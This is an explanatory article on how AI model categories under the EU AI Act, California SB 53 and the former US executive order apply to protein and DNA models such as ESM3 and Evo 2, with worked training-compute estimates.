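# How labels such as "language model" decide which safety tests and laws apply to multimodal and scientific AI models

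## What the labels mean and what depends on them

Most rules about AI cover some kinds of model and leave out others. A model is the trained part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Lawmakers, regulators and AI companies sort models into categories such as "language model", "foundation model", "general-purpose AI model" and "frontier model", and attach duties to these categories, such as safety tests, documentation, reports to a government and export licences. Researchers coined several of these names for their own purposes before any law used them. Models now produce images, speech, robot movements, proteins and DNA as well as text, and many of them are hard to categorize.

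The EU's AI Act may treat two models differently even if they took about the same amount of computing to train. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe a hypothetical text model, of the kind that runs a chatbot, trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations on text from the internet and other sources. The Commission thinks this is likely a general-purpose AI model under the Act, so its developer would have to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The largest version of ESM3, a real model that designs proteins, took slightly more computing to train, at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, according to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024). Yet Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose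 AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Act does not appear to regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way, though they think it should.

The kind of output, not the amount of computing, mostly explains the difference. Knowing how these models work helps explain why someone would treat the two outputs differently or alike.

### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model works on tokens, units that in ordinary text are words or pieces of words. The developer fixes a vocabulary of tokens, turns a large body of text into sequences of them, and trains the model on one exercise: given the tokens so far, put a probability on every token that could come next. *Large Language Models* (2026), an account of the subject for mathematicians, treats this as the core of the method. The probability of a whole sequence is then a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

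p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers a little at a time so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this with the longer sequence.

Nobody has to label the training data by hand, because the text already contains the right answer. Researchers call this self-supervision. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most distinctive feature of general-purpose AI, because a model that learns to predict missing words builds an internal representation of words that can also be used for tasks nobody trained it on.

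Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. For many text models, the European Commission suggests estimating it as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. One of its examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This measure is useful to a regulator because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines model size and quantity of data in one number. The Commission concedes, however, that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

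Nothing in the procedure requires the tokens to be words. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds, so a biologist can write it as a string of letters. DNA needs only four. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* describes the training of ESM-1b, an ancestor of ESM3, on 250 million protein sequences. Its developers used a variant of the exercise, masked language modelling: hide a random set of positions, M, and have the model guess each hidden amino acid from the rest of the chain. Training pushes down the penalty

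−Σ log p(xᵢ | the visible part of the chain), summed over the positions i in M

If a model assigns equal probability to all 20 amino acids, the right one gets a probability of 1/20 and the penalty for that position is about 3.0. If the right one gets a probability of 1/2, the penalty falls to about 0.7.

Judging by *ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale's announcement of the model, getting from there to ESM3 largely meant turning more things into tokens. The company converted a protein's three-dimensional structure and its function into separate alphabets, so that one model could learn sequence, structure and function together. To get a new protein, a user starts from a chain with every position hidden, specifies whatever is already known, and lets the model fill in the rest step by step. The company made a new fluorescent protein this way, with a sequence only 58% similar to that of its closest known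 relative.

The Commission's shortcut for text models gives a sensible answer even here. For a model with 98 billion parameters, 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or somewhat more than two passes over the 771 billion unique tokens that Hayes and colleagues report.

DNA models follow the same pattern. Evo 2, one of the best known, learned from about nine trillion base pairs, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University survey, already listed text, images, speech, tables, protein sequences and organic molecules as fields where researchers were using similar sequence models.

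### "Language model" as a method and as a subject

"Language model" can now mean either a model that predicts tokens, whatever the tokens stand for, or a model of human language. Hayes and colleagues use the first sense in the title of a paper about proteins, and their abstract calls ESM3 a "frontier multimodal generative language model". Biologists routinely use the term this way. Chan and colleagues, for example, write of "protein language models" and "genomic language models", and add "general-purpose" when they mean the large language models behind chatbots.

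Most other people take "language" in "language model" to mean the model's subject matter. A lawyer who reads that a rule covers models that "generate language" will probably think of speech and writing, and ESM3's legal position in the EU depends heavily on whether that reading is right.

Some people think the name is wrong even for chatbots. In September 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) copied to his blog, that large language models "have little to do with language" and that the name is just historical. He described them as general tools for modelling streams of tokens, which could also be image patches, chunks of audio, choices of action or molecules. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had already noted in *Frontier AI Regulation* that the term was going out of date, since several leading "language models" could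 also handle images. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-4, an OpenAI model of that period, as processing and generating images and holding spoken conversations in real time, without a fundamental change to the underlying model.

Karpathy seems right about the mechanism, but his suggested replacement, "autoregressive transformers", would exclude ESM3, which the old name covers. Autoregressive models predict each token from the earlier ones, while ESM3 learned by filling in gaps.

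There is also a case for keeping human language as a regulatory category. The European Commission argues that models which generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. That may well be true, but it does little to show how much harm could come from a model that can only design proteins.

### Where the other names came from

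*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a paper by Stanford researchers, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data, generally with self-supervision at scale, and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The researchers found "language model" too narrow. They also rejected "general-purpose model" because it leaves out something they thought essential, that the model is unfinished and somebody has to adapt it before it does a particular job.

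EU legislators then settled on "general-purpose AI model", nearly the phrase that Stanford had rejected. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, Aspen Digital, 2026) traces how this happened. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, which works for software that screens job applications but not for a chatbot, which has no single purpose. After ChatGPT took off in late 2022, the European Parliament wanted public disclosures for all foundation models, while the Council (the member states' governments) preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct. The Commission proposed tiers, with heavier duties for the most capable models, and the final Act adopted them. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition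 depends mainly on what the model can do and much less on its unfinished state.

Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, coined the term "biological design tool" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) for systems that learn from biological data and can help design proteins or other biological agents. Sandbrink wanted to separate two risks that people were conflating. Chatbots might make misuse easier by giving more people access to knowledge that experts already have, while design tools might increase the maximum harm by extending what experts themselves can do. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time. The two categories overlap, since Sandbrink counts protein language models among the design tools and expected that large language models with extra training on biological data could one day become the most powerful design tools.

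A month later, Anderljung and colleagues used the term "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The group came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wrote "could" because many of the precautions they proposed come before anyone knows what a model can do. They avoided "general-purpose AI" so that nobody would confuse their category with the EU's. They left out narrow models, even dangerous ones such as a model that searches for toxic compounds, because they thought more targeted regulation would suit these better. But a foundation model still counted if someone could adapt it to do severe harm in a narrow field.

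They admitted that the definition was too imprecise for regulatory use and suggested a very large amount of training compute as an initial way to identify candidates. California's legislature later took a similar approach in SB 53, a 2025 law that defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This definition omits the possibility of severe danger, which was the whole reason for the original category, but it still excludes narrow models. Lenhart and colleagues list narrower models that pose foreseeable harm among the things the law would miss.

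Because the labels overlap so much, some writers no longer separate them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) groups large language models, general-purpose models, foundation models and frontier models under one term, "GPAI/foundation models". This is reasonable for voluntary guidance but would not work in a statute, because people need to know whether the law applies to them.

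### What a label can decide

Most obviously, a label can determine whether a law applies at all. ESM3 and the text model show this in the EU, and the contrast between them was once reversed in the United States. Lenhart and colleagues recount that the reporting scheme around President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a general threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a much lower one, 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A chatbot at 10^24 FLOP was a hundred times below the general threshold, while ESM3's largest version was about ten times above the lower one, if it counted as a model of biological sequences. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

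Labels also affect which tests a model gets, partly through law and partly because different tests suit different systems. EU law requires model evaluations, including adversarial testing, only for models in the systemic risk tier, the stricter category for the most capable general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues point out that a system with one task has an obvious test, since evaluators can hold back data with known answers and count how often the system gets them right. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators fall back on benchmarks of broad abilities, such as reasoning, whose connection to real use is often weak.

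The difference is clearer in tests of biological risk. For chatbots, evaluators often compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI study with 100 participants that found at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4. That design makes little sense for ESM3, which cannot give a novice instructions. A more useful test would measure what a trained biologist can design with it. Safeguards also differ. Chan and colleagues argue that alignment techniques for general-purpose models, the methods developers use to make a model behave as intended, transfer poorly to biological models. The developers of Evo 2 relied partly on excluding the genomes of viruses known to infect humans from its training data.

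The labels also affect who has legal duties. In EU law, the duties for a general-purpose AI model fall on its "provider". The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines the provider as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. Someone who fine-tunes the model (trains it further for their own purposes) becomes a provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. California's SB 53 puts its duties mostly on "frontier developers", a term it defines using "frontier model".

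The AI Act can also make unexpected people responsible for a system. Lenhart and colleagues repeat the example of a schoolteacher who decides to use a language model to evaluate students. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, and a person who puts a general-purpose system to such a use can become the provider of a high-risk system. It is unclear whether the teacher, or the school, would then have to meet a provider's risk management and documentation requirements.

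### Descriptive labels and legal definitions

A word in a paper's title or on a product page doesn't put a model into a legal category, and a developer can't take a model out of one by choosing a modest name. EvolutionaryScale calls ESM3 a "frontier" model, which was fair among biological models of its time, but California's threshold for a frontier model is more than ninety times ESM3's training compute. The full title of *Speaking the Language of Science* (2026) describes a "general-purpose generative foundation model" for the natural sciences. That phrase resembles the names of two legal categories, but doesn't by itself place the model in either. Biologists have called even ESM-1b "general-purpose", meaning that it is useful for many tasks with proteins. Qureshi and colleagues find the AI Act's text ambiguous on whether that kind of generality, inside a single field, is enough for the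 Act.

The definition in the law is binding, including all its conditions, which can be vague. The AI Act does not define "significant generality", and Lenhart and colleagues note that the European Commission's guidelines do not explain what "competently" means. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer who ignores them is relying on a court to disagree with the Commission.

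The term "foundation model" also changes meaning between laws. Under the Biden order, a "dual-use foundation model" needed at least tens of billions of parameters and had to perform at a high level, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. California's SB 53 requires a "foundation model" to be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, but sets no minimum size and doesn't mention danger. The 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3, which anyone can download, was too small to meet the Biden order's definition, whatever it could do. Under SB 53, its size doesn't affect whether it is a foundation model, and the dispute would be over whether billions of proteins make a "broad" data set.

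## Gathering the facts that decide a model's category

Laws, export controls and company policies define their categories differently, but they draw on much the same facts about a model. It saves time to collect these before reading any rule, and to collect them separately for each version of the model that people can use:

1. Inputs and outputs: which kinds of data the model takes in and which it produces.
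2. Training data: what it contains, in what proportions, and what the developer left out.
3. Training compute: the number of FLOP, how someone arrived at it, and how far off it could be.
4. Tasks: what the model does well, and the evidence for each task.
5. Release: whether people can download it or only use it through the developer's servers, on what licence, and since when.
6. Developer: who trained the model, and who supplies it under their own name.
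7. Base model: whether the developer started from an existing model, and how much training they added.

A model's inputs and outputs are easy to describe too coarsely. ESM3 users can ask for a protein by giving keywords for its function, yet Qureshi and colleagues write that the model receives no human-language input at any stage. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, the ESM3 paper by Hayes and colleagues, lists function as both an input and an output. Keywords are very different from conversation, but they belong in the record because some rules depend on whether a model handles language.

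For training data, the proportions can matter more than the contents. The lower compute threshold in President Biden's executive order covered only models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, gives the example of Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations. Its training data included protein and gene databases but was mostly other material, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply. Epoch AI also notes that a model trained with 10^25 operations typically learns from around ten trillion tokens. Such a model could train on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences without its data being "primarily" biological.

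The evidence on tasks should be specific too. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the DNA model Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations on many bacterial and human proteins about as well as leading protein models. The developers deliberately left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of the training data, and Evo 2's predictions for proteins from those viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. An entry saying only that Evo 2 "predicts the effects of mutations" would therefore be too broad.

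It is best to read a model's licence itself, because descriptions of it can conflict. Qureshi and colleagues describe the downloadable version of ESM3 as free for academic and research purposes. *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, a copy of its model card on the sharing site Hugging Face, carries the MIT licence, which also allows commercial use. The difference could matter in the EU, where a research-only licence does not qualify a model for the open-source exemptions.

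Identifying the responsible developer can also take work. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the institute developed Evo 2 with the chip company NVIDIA and brought in researchers from three California universities. When a consortium has a model developed and releases it, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though it decides case by case. A website that merely hosts someone else's model is not the provider.

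### Estimating compute from parameters and tokens

The Commission's formula for text models needs only the number of parameters, P, and the number of training tokens, D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

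D is the number of tokens the model processed, so a token processed twice counts twice. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters made 164 passes through a data set of 61 billion tokens. That makes about ten trillion training tokens and roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the size of the data set instead would give less than 10^21 FLOP.

The Commission offers this shortcut only for some "dense" transformers. A transformer is the design behind most language models, and a dense one uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, using the 37 billion figure gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate in Brixi and colleagues' comparison of large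 models. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model well above the 10^25 line for the EU's systemic risk tier.

### Estimating compute from hardware

The alternative in the annex to the European Commission's guidelines starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and U is the fraction of that maximum the chips achieved on average. This suits models for which the token formula does not work, including many image generators. The Commission's example is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, a common type of AI chip. With a maximum of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and an assumed 50% utilisation, the result is

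200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 10^23. If the chips had averaged 45% utilisation, the result would have been slightly under 10^23, so the assumed utilisation can determine whether a model falls above or below a threshold.

Enough is known about xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model from 2023, to try both methods. Epoch AI lists 100 billion parameters and one trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP. It also reports that the developers used 768 A100 chips between 18 January and 30 June. That is about three million chip-hours, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilisation, nearly three times the first estimate. The two estimates agree only if the chips averaged less than 19% of their maximum over the whole period. Most likely they stood idle for part of it or ran well below 50%. The token estimate seems more trustworthy here, because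 the dates show how long the developers used the chips but not how heavily.

### What the Commission counts

The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. Its indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is that training used more than 10^23 FLOP and that the model can produce certain kinds of output. For this criterion, a developer counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. To determine whether a model is in the systemic risk tier, the developer has to count cumulative compute, which in principle includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

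Cumulative compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model produced, unless that data is publicly accessible. Discarded examples count too, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If a developer merges several trained models, or starts from the parameters of an existing one, the compute used to train those earlier models is also included.

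Developers can leave out the compute they use for testing a model, for failed experiments that contributed only knowledge, and for auxiliary models that score answers during training. They can also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a model learns to imitate another, usually larger one. A distilled model can therefore be very capable and still have a low compute count. The compute used to generate private training examples with the parent seems to count, as synthetic data, but it will normally be much less than the compute used to train the parent.

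The Commission treats whatever the original developer does after the main training run as part of the same model, so later rounds of training add to the total, even after release. Other people who modify the model become providers themselves if they use more than a third of the original training compute, so they need to know that figure. If they can neither find nor estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic risk tier and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

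The Commission accepts estimates that the provider, in its best judgement, considers accurate to within 30%, and expects the provider to write down the assumptions behind them. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

### ESM3

EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Each size had its own main training run, so for the Commission's purposes they are best treated as three models. Hayes and colleagues report 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for ESM3 "at its largest scale", but Qureshi and colleagues, citing the same paper, attribute that figure, and 771 billion tokens, to the smallest version. They conclude that even this version exceeds 10^23 FLOP by an order of magnitude.

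These numbers cannot all be right. A model with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens would need about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the reported amount. The reported amount fits the largest version, for which the formula and the developers' own total both give about 1.8 trillion training tokens. For the smallest version, the same amount would require

1.07 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 1.4 × 10^9) ≈ 127 trillion tokens

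That would be about 165 passes over the 771 billion unique tokens. NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* also attributes the high compute to the 98-billion-parameter model, which it says used roughly 25 times as much as its predecessor, ESM2.

The developers trained the open 1.4-billion-parameter version on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a fortieth of the Commission's figure of 10^23. Even the 7-billion-parameter version used only about a quarter of the Commission's figure.

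The mistake is easy to make because the figure of 771 billion tokens is widely repeated with little explanation. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* gives it for the small open version. The technology news site The Decoder wrote that ESM3 processed 771 billion tokens during training, but this is the number of unique tokens in the data. Brixi and colleagues list it beside 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP in their comparison of models, although 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens would give only 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

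The correction matters a lot for Qureshi and colleagues' argument. They chose to analyse the open version because a malicious user could most easily copy and run it. They present its kind of output as the obstacle to meeting the Commission's criterion, but the open version also falls short on compute. Even if the Commission decided that proteins are a language, the open version would still not meet the criterion. Only the 98-billion-parameter version would, and people can use that one only through the company's servers, which have safety filters.

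Their main conclusion still holds, since the Act appears to cover the open version even less than they thought. One of their arguments for including it also holds, based on a passage in the Act's preamble about models with at least a billion parameters. The criterion is also only indicative, and a model below the 10^23 threshold can still qualify in exceptional cases. None of this shows how much harm the open version could do.

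Synthetic data hardly changes the result for the largest version. Hayes and colleagues used predicted protein structures from existing databases and generated extra protein sequences with a separate model. Unless those sequences are public, the compute used to generate them would count towards the systemic risk threshold. But the separate model had only about 200 million parameters, so the addition would be tiny compared with 10^24 FLOP.

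### Evo 2

For the largest version of Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues publish everything the formula needs:

6 × 40.3 × 10^9 × 9.3 × 10^12 ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

The Evo 2 paper gives the same figure. The Commission's shortcut doesn't strictly cover Evo 2, which combines the attention mechanism of a transformer with other components. The estimate also leaves out the extra computation needed to process long sequences. Evo 2 was trained on 7.7 trillion of its tokens in sequences of at most 8,192 tokens and on the rest in longer ones, up to a million, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. It would have to be more than four times as high to reach 10^25.

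The version called "7B" is much closer to a threshold. It has 6.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Using the seven billion in its name would give 1.01 × 10^23, which is over the threshold. Both figures fall within the Commission's 30% margin, so the sensible entry is "borderline", with the calculation attached.

| Version | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^23? |
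|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, largest | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| ESM3, middle | 7 billion | 0.56 trillion | 2.4 × 10^22 | No |
| ESM3, open | 1.4 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.5 × 10^21 | No |
| Evo 2 40B | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Evo 2 7B | 6.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 9.4 × 10^22 | Borderline |
| Evo 2 1B | 1.1 billion | 1 trillion | 6.6 × 10^21 | No |

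An estimate of training compute can also be too high if it uses the size of the data set instead of the number of tokens processed in training. The Evo 2 data set has 8.8 trillion tokens. The 40B version trained on slightly more than that, so the mistake lowers its estimate by about 5%. The 7B version trained on much less, and the same mistake would raise its estimate to 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times the Commission's threshold.

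Developers also add new models to existing families. According to *Evo 2*, the guide that accompanies the model's code, a later version with 20 billion parameters performs about as well as the 40B at twice the speed. The 20B needs its own entry. The 40B's training compute would count towards the 20B's total for the systemic risk threshold if Arc built the 20B from the 40B's parameters, but not if Arc only used the 40B as a teacher in distillation.

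### Base models and developers' labels

Leaving out the base model understates a model's training compute, as Evo 1.5 shows. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* reports that Evo 1.5 extended the training of Evo 1, an earlier DNA model, from 315 billion to 470 billion tokens. The model has seven billion parameters, so the added training comes to about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, while all the training together comes to 2 × 10^22, three times as much.

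The added training was 49% of the earlier training, measured in tokens. Comparing tokens is enough here because the number of parameters stayed the same. If a separate company had done the same to a general-purpose model, it would have passed the Commission's one-third threshold and taken on a provider's duties for the modification.

A base model can also change other entries on the list. Epoch AI describes a model made by fine-tuning LLaMA-7b, a text model, on instructions about proteins. Most of its training was on ordinary text, which could decide whether it counts as "primarily" biological, even though it would look like a biological model from the fine-tuning data alone.

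Developers' labels are the least reliable evidence, even when they are honest. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, 2026) calls Evo 2 a "biological foundation model", while the guide to its code calls it a "DNA language model". NVIDIA presents it as a multimodal model that covers DNA, RNA and protein. Each description is defensible, because DNA encodes both RNA and proteins and the model can make predictions about all three. But Brixi and colleagues state that it learns from DNA sequence alone, and the sequences it generates are also DNA. The entry under inputs and outputs should therefore be "DNA in, DNA out".

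## Testing whether the EU's general-purpose rules apply

In the EU, a developer should start with Article 3(63) of the AI Act, which defines a general-purpose AI model. The systemic risk tier covers only general-purpose models, so a model outside the definition can't be in it, however much compute its developer used.

### The definition in Article 3(63)

To count as general-purpose, a model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Other developers must also be able to build it into a variety of systems or applications. The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data, but a model trained differently could also qualify.

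The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The supply can be free, so uploading a model for anyone to download can count. The European Commission also includes models that a company uses for internal processes if those processes are essential to a service it provides to others or affect people's rights in the EU. In its FAQ on the Act, the Commission mentions a separate exemption for models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development.

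The definition contains no numbers. Two recitals (numbered paragraphs of the Act's preamble, which guide interpretation but create no duties) are slightly more concrete. Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters that are trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale should count as general enough. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

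### The Commission's indicative criterion

Paragraph 17 of the July 2025 guidelines turns these recitals into a two-part test. The European Commission will normally consider a model general-purpose if "its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP" and it can "generate language (whether in the form of text or audio)" or generate images or video from text. Footnotes add that text includes computer code and audio includes speech.

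The closing bracket comes after "audio", so text and speech are two forms of language, while images and video are separate kinds of output. Some papers misplace the brackets, which can make images look like a kind of language. Legal summaries can also be imprecise. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the second part as the ability to generate "language/images/audio", which would cover any model that produces sound.

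Paragraph 19 explains the choice of outputs. Language comes first because the Commission thinks it gives models the widest range of abilities. The case for images and video is weaker, and the Commission concedes that these models usually have fewer capabilities and uses. It includes text-to-image and text-to-video models because they can make so many different images and videos that they suit many distinct tasks. Recital 99 supports the Commission by explicitly naming images and video, although one could argue that drawing a cat and drawing a bridge are the same task.

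When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the criterion's training compute threshold and another 126 that might, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

### Why 10^22 became 10^23

The European Commission's consultation draft of April 2025 set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, rather than the final 10^23. Both numbers are attempts to express recital 98 as an amount of compute, based on what developers typically use to train a model with about a billion parameters. The draft's reference models included several below 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission later judged unrepresentative because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. The final guidelines list eight reference models, which range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and five of them lie between 10^23 and 2 ×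 10^23.

The change matters most for small models. Under the Commission's formula for text models, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion training tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion.

It also created a mismatch between the criterion and the recital it is based on. One of the eight reference models, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, seems to fit recital 98, but its training compute of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP is too low to meet the criterion. The Commission is unlikely to enforce the rules against the provider of such a model for now, but a court could give the recital more weight.

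The 10^23 figure is not in the Act, and the Commission can change it by revising the guidelines. The Commission is also considering benchmarks as an alternative but has not adopted any.

### Exceptions in both directions

Paragraph 20 allows exceptions. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or can't competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a model that doesn't meet the criterion is general-purpose if it has significant generality and can competently perform such a range.

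The European Commission illustrates this mostly with hypothetical models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold:

| What the model does | Does it meet the criterion? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on a broad range of it | Yes | Likely yes |
| Transcribes speech | Yes, because it generates text | No, if it can do little else |
| Reads text aloud | Yes, because it generates speech | No, if it can do little else |
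| Increases the resolution of images | Yes, because it generates images | No, if it can do little else |
| Fills in missing parts of images | Yes, because it generates images | No, if it can do little else |
| Generates music from prompts and lyrics | Yes, because sung lyrics are speech | No, if it can do little else |
| Generates sound effects and poor-quality speech | Yes, because even poor speech is language | No, if it can do little else |
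| Plays chess or video games | No | No, if it can do little else |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | No, if it can do little else |

Six of the nine models meet the criterion and fall outside the rules only because of an exception, so exceptions may be common in practice. A model can also lose its exception easily. If a developer extended the transcription model to translate recordings, summarise them and answer questions about them, the model would probably become general-purpose. A weather model extended to predict floods and crop yields would still fail the criterion, and anyone who wanted to regulate it under these rules would have to show that it was general enough despite that.

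The image examples don't quite fit the wording of paragraph 17, which refers to "text-to-image" and "text-to-video". A model that increases resolution takes an image as input, not text, yet the Commission treats it as meeting the criterion because it "can generate images". This example suggests that the Commission cares more about a model's output than its input, but the chess and weather examples use paragraph 17's terms again.

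The music example is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning for images. A text-to-image model counts as general because prompts can produce such varied pictures. Prompts can produce very varied music too, but the Commission treats making music as a narrow set of tasks. It doesn't explain the difference in the guidelines, though one possible reason is that people use pictures for more purposes, such as diagrams, advertisements and product designs.

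They also give no example of a model that fails the criterion but is general-purpose. This is the exception that matters most for models with unusual outputs, and a developer has only the wording of the definition to decide whether it applies.

### The presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP

A general-purpose model belongs in the systemic risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Because this threshold is in the Act itself, the Commission can change it only by adopting a delegated act, a formal kind of secondary legislation.

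The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the notification can be due before training ends. In the notification, the provider may use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. But the provider has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. The provider can't argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

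The presumption applies whatever kind of output a model produces. A general-purpose text-to-video model enters the tier if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, just as a chatbot would. Its provider could then argue that it can't do what the best language models can. It is unclear whether this argument would succeed, because the Act refers to "the most advanced models" without specifying whether to compare a video model with other video models or with models of every kind.

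The European Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The provider of a designated model can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The two tiers have very different duties:

| Duty | General-purpose | General-purpose, open-source | Systemic risk |
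|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to developers who build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission of the model | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
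| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

The lower tier mostly covers transparency and copyright. Providers of models in this tier must record how they tested the model and what they found, but they don't have to test it for dangerous capabilities. The upper tier covers large-scale harms. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks, manipulation, AI that escapes human control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards.

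In both tiers, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Voice, video, world and robot models

The guidelines don't discuss voice assistants, image-to-video models, interactive world models or robot models. The conclusions about them below are inferences from the definition and the Commission's examples, and the Commission or a court could disagree.

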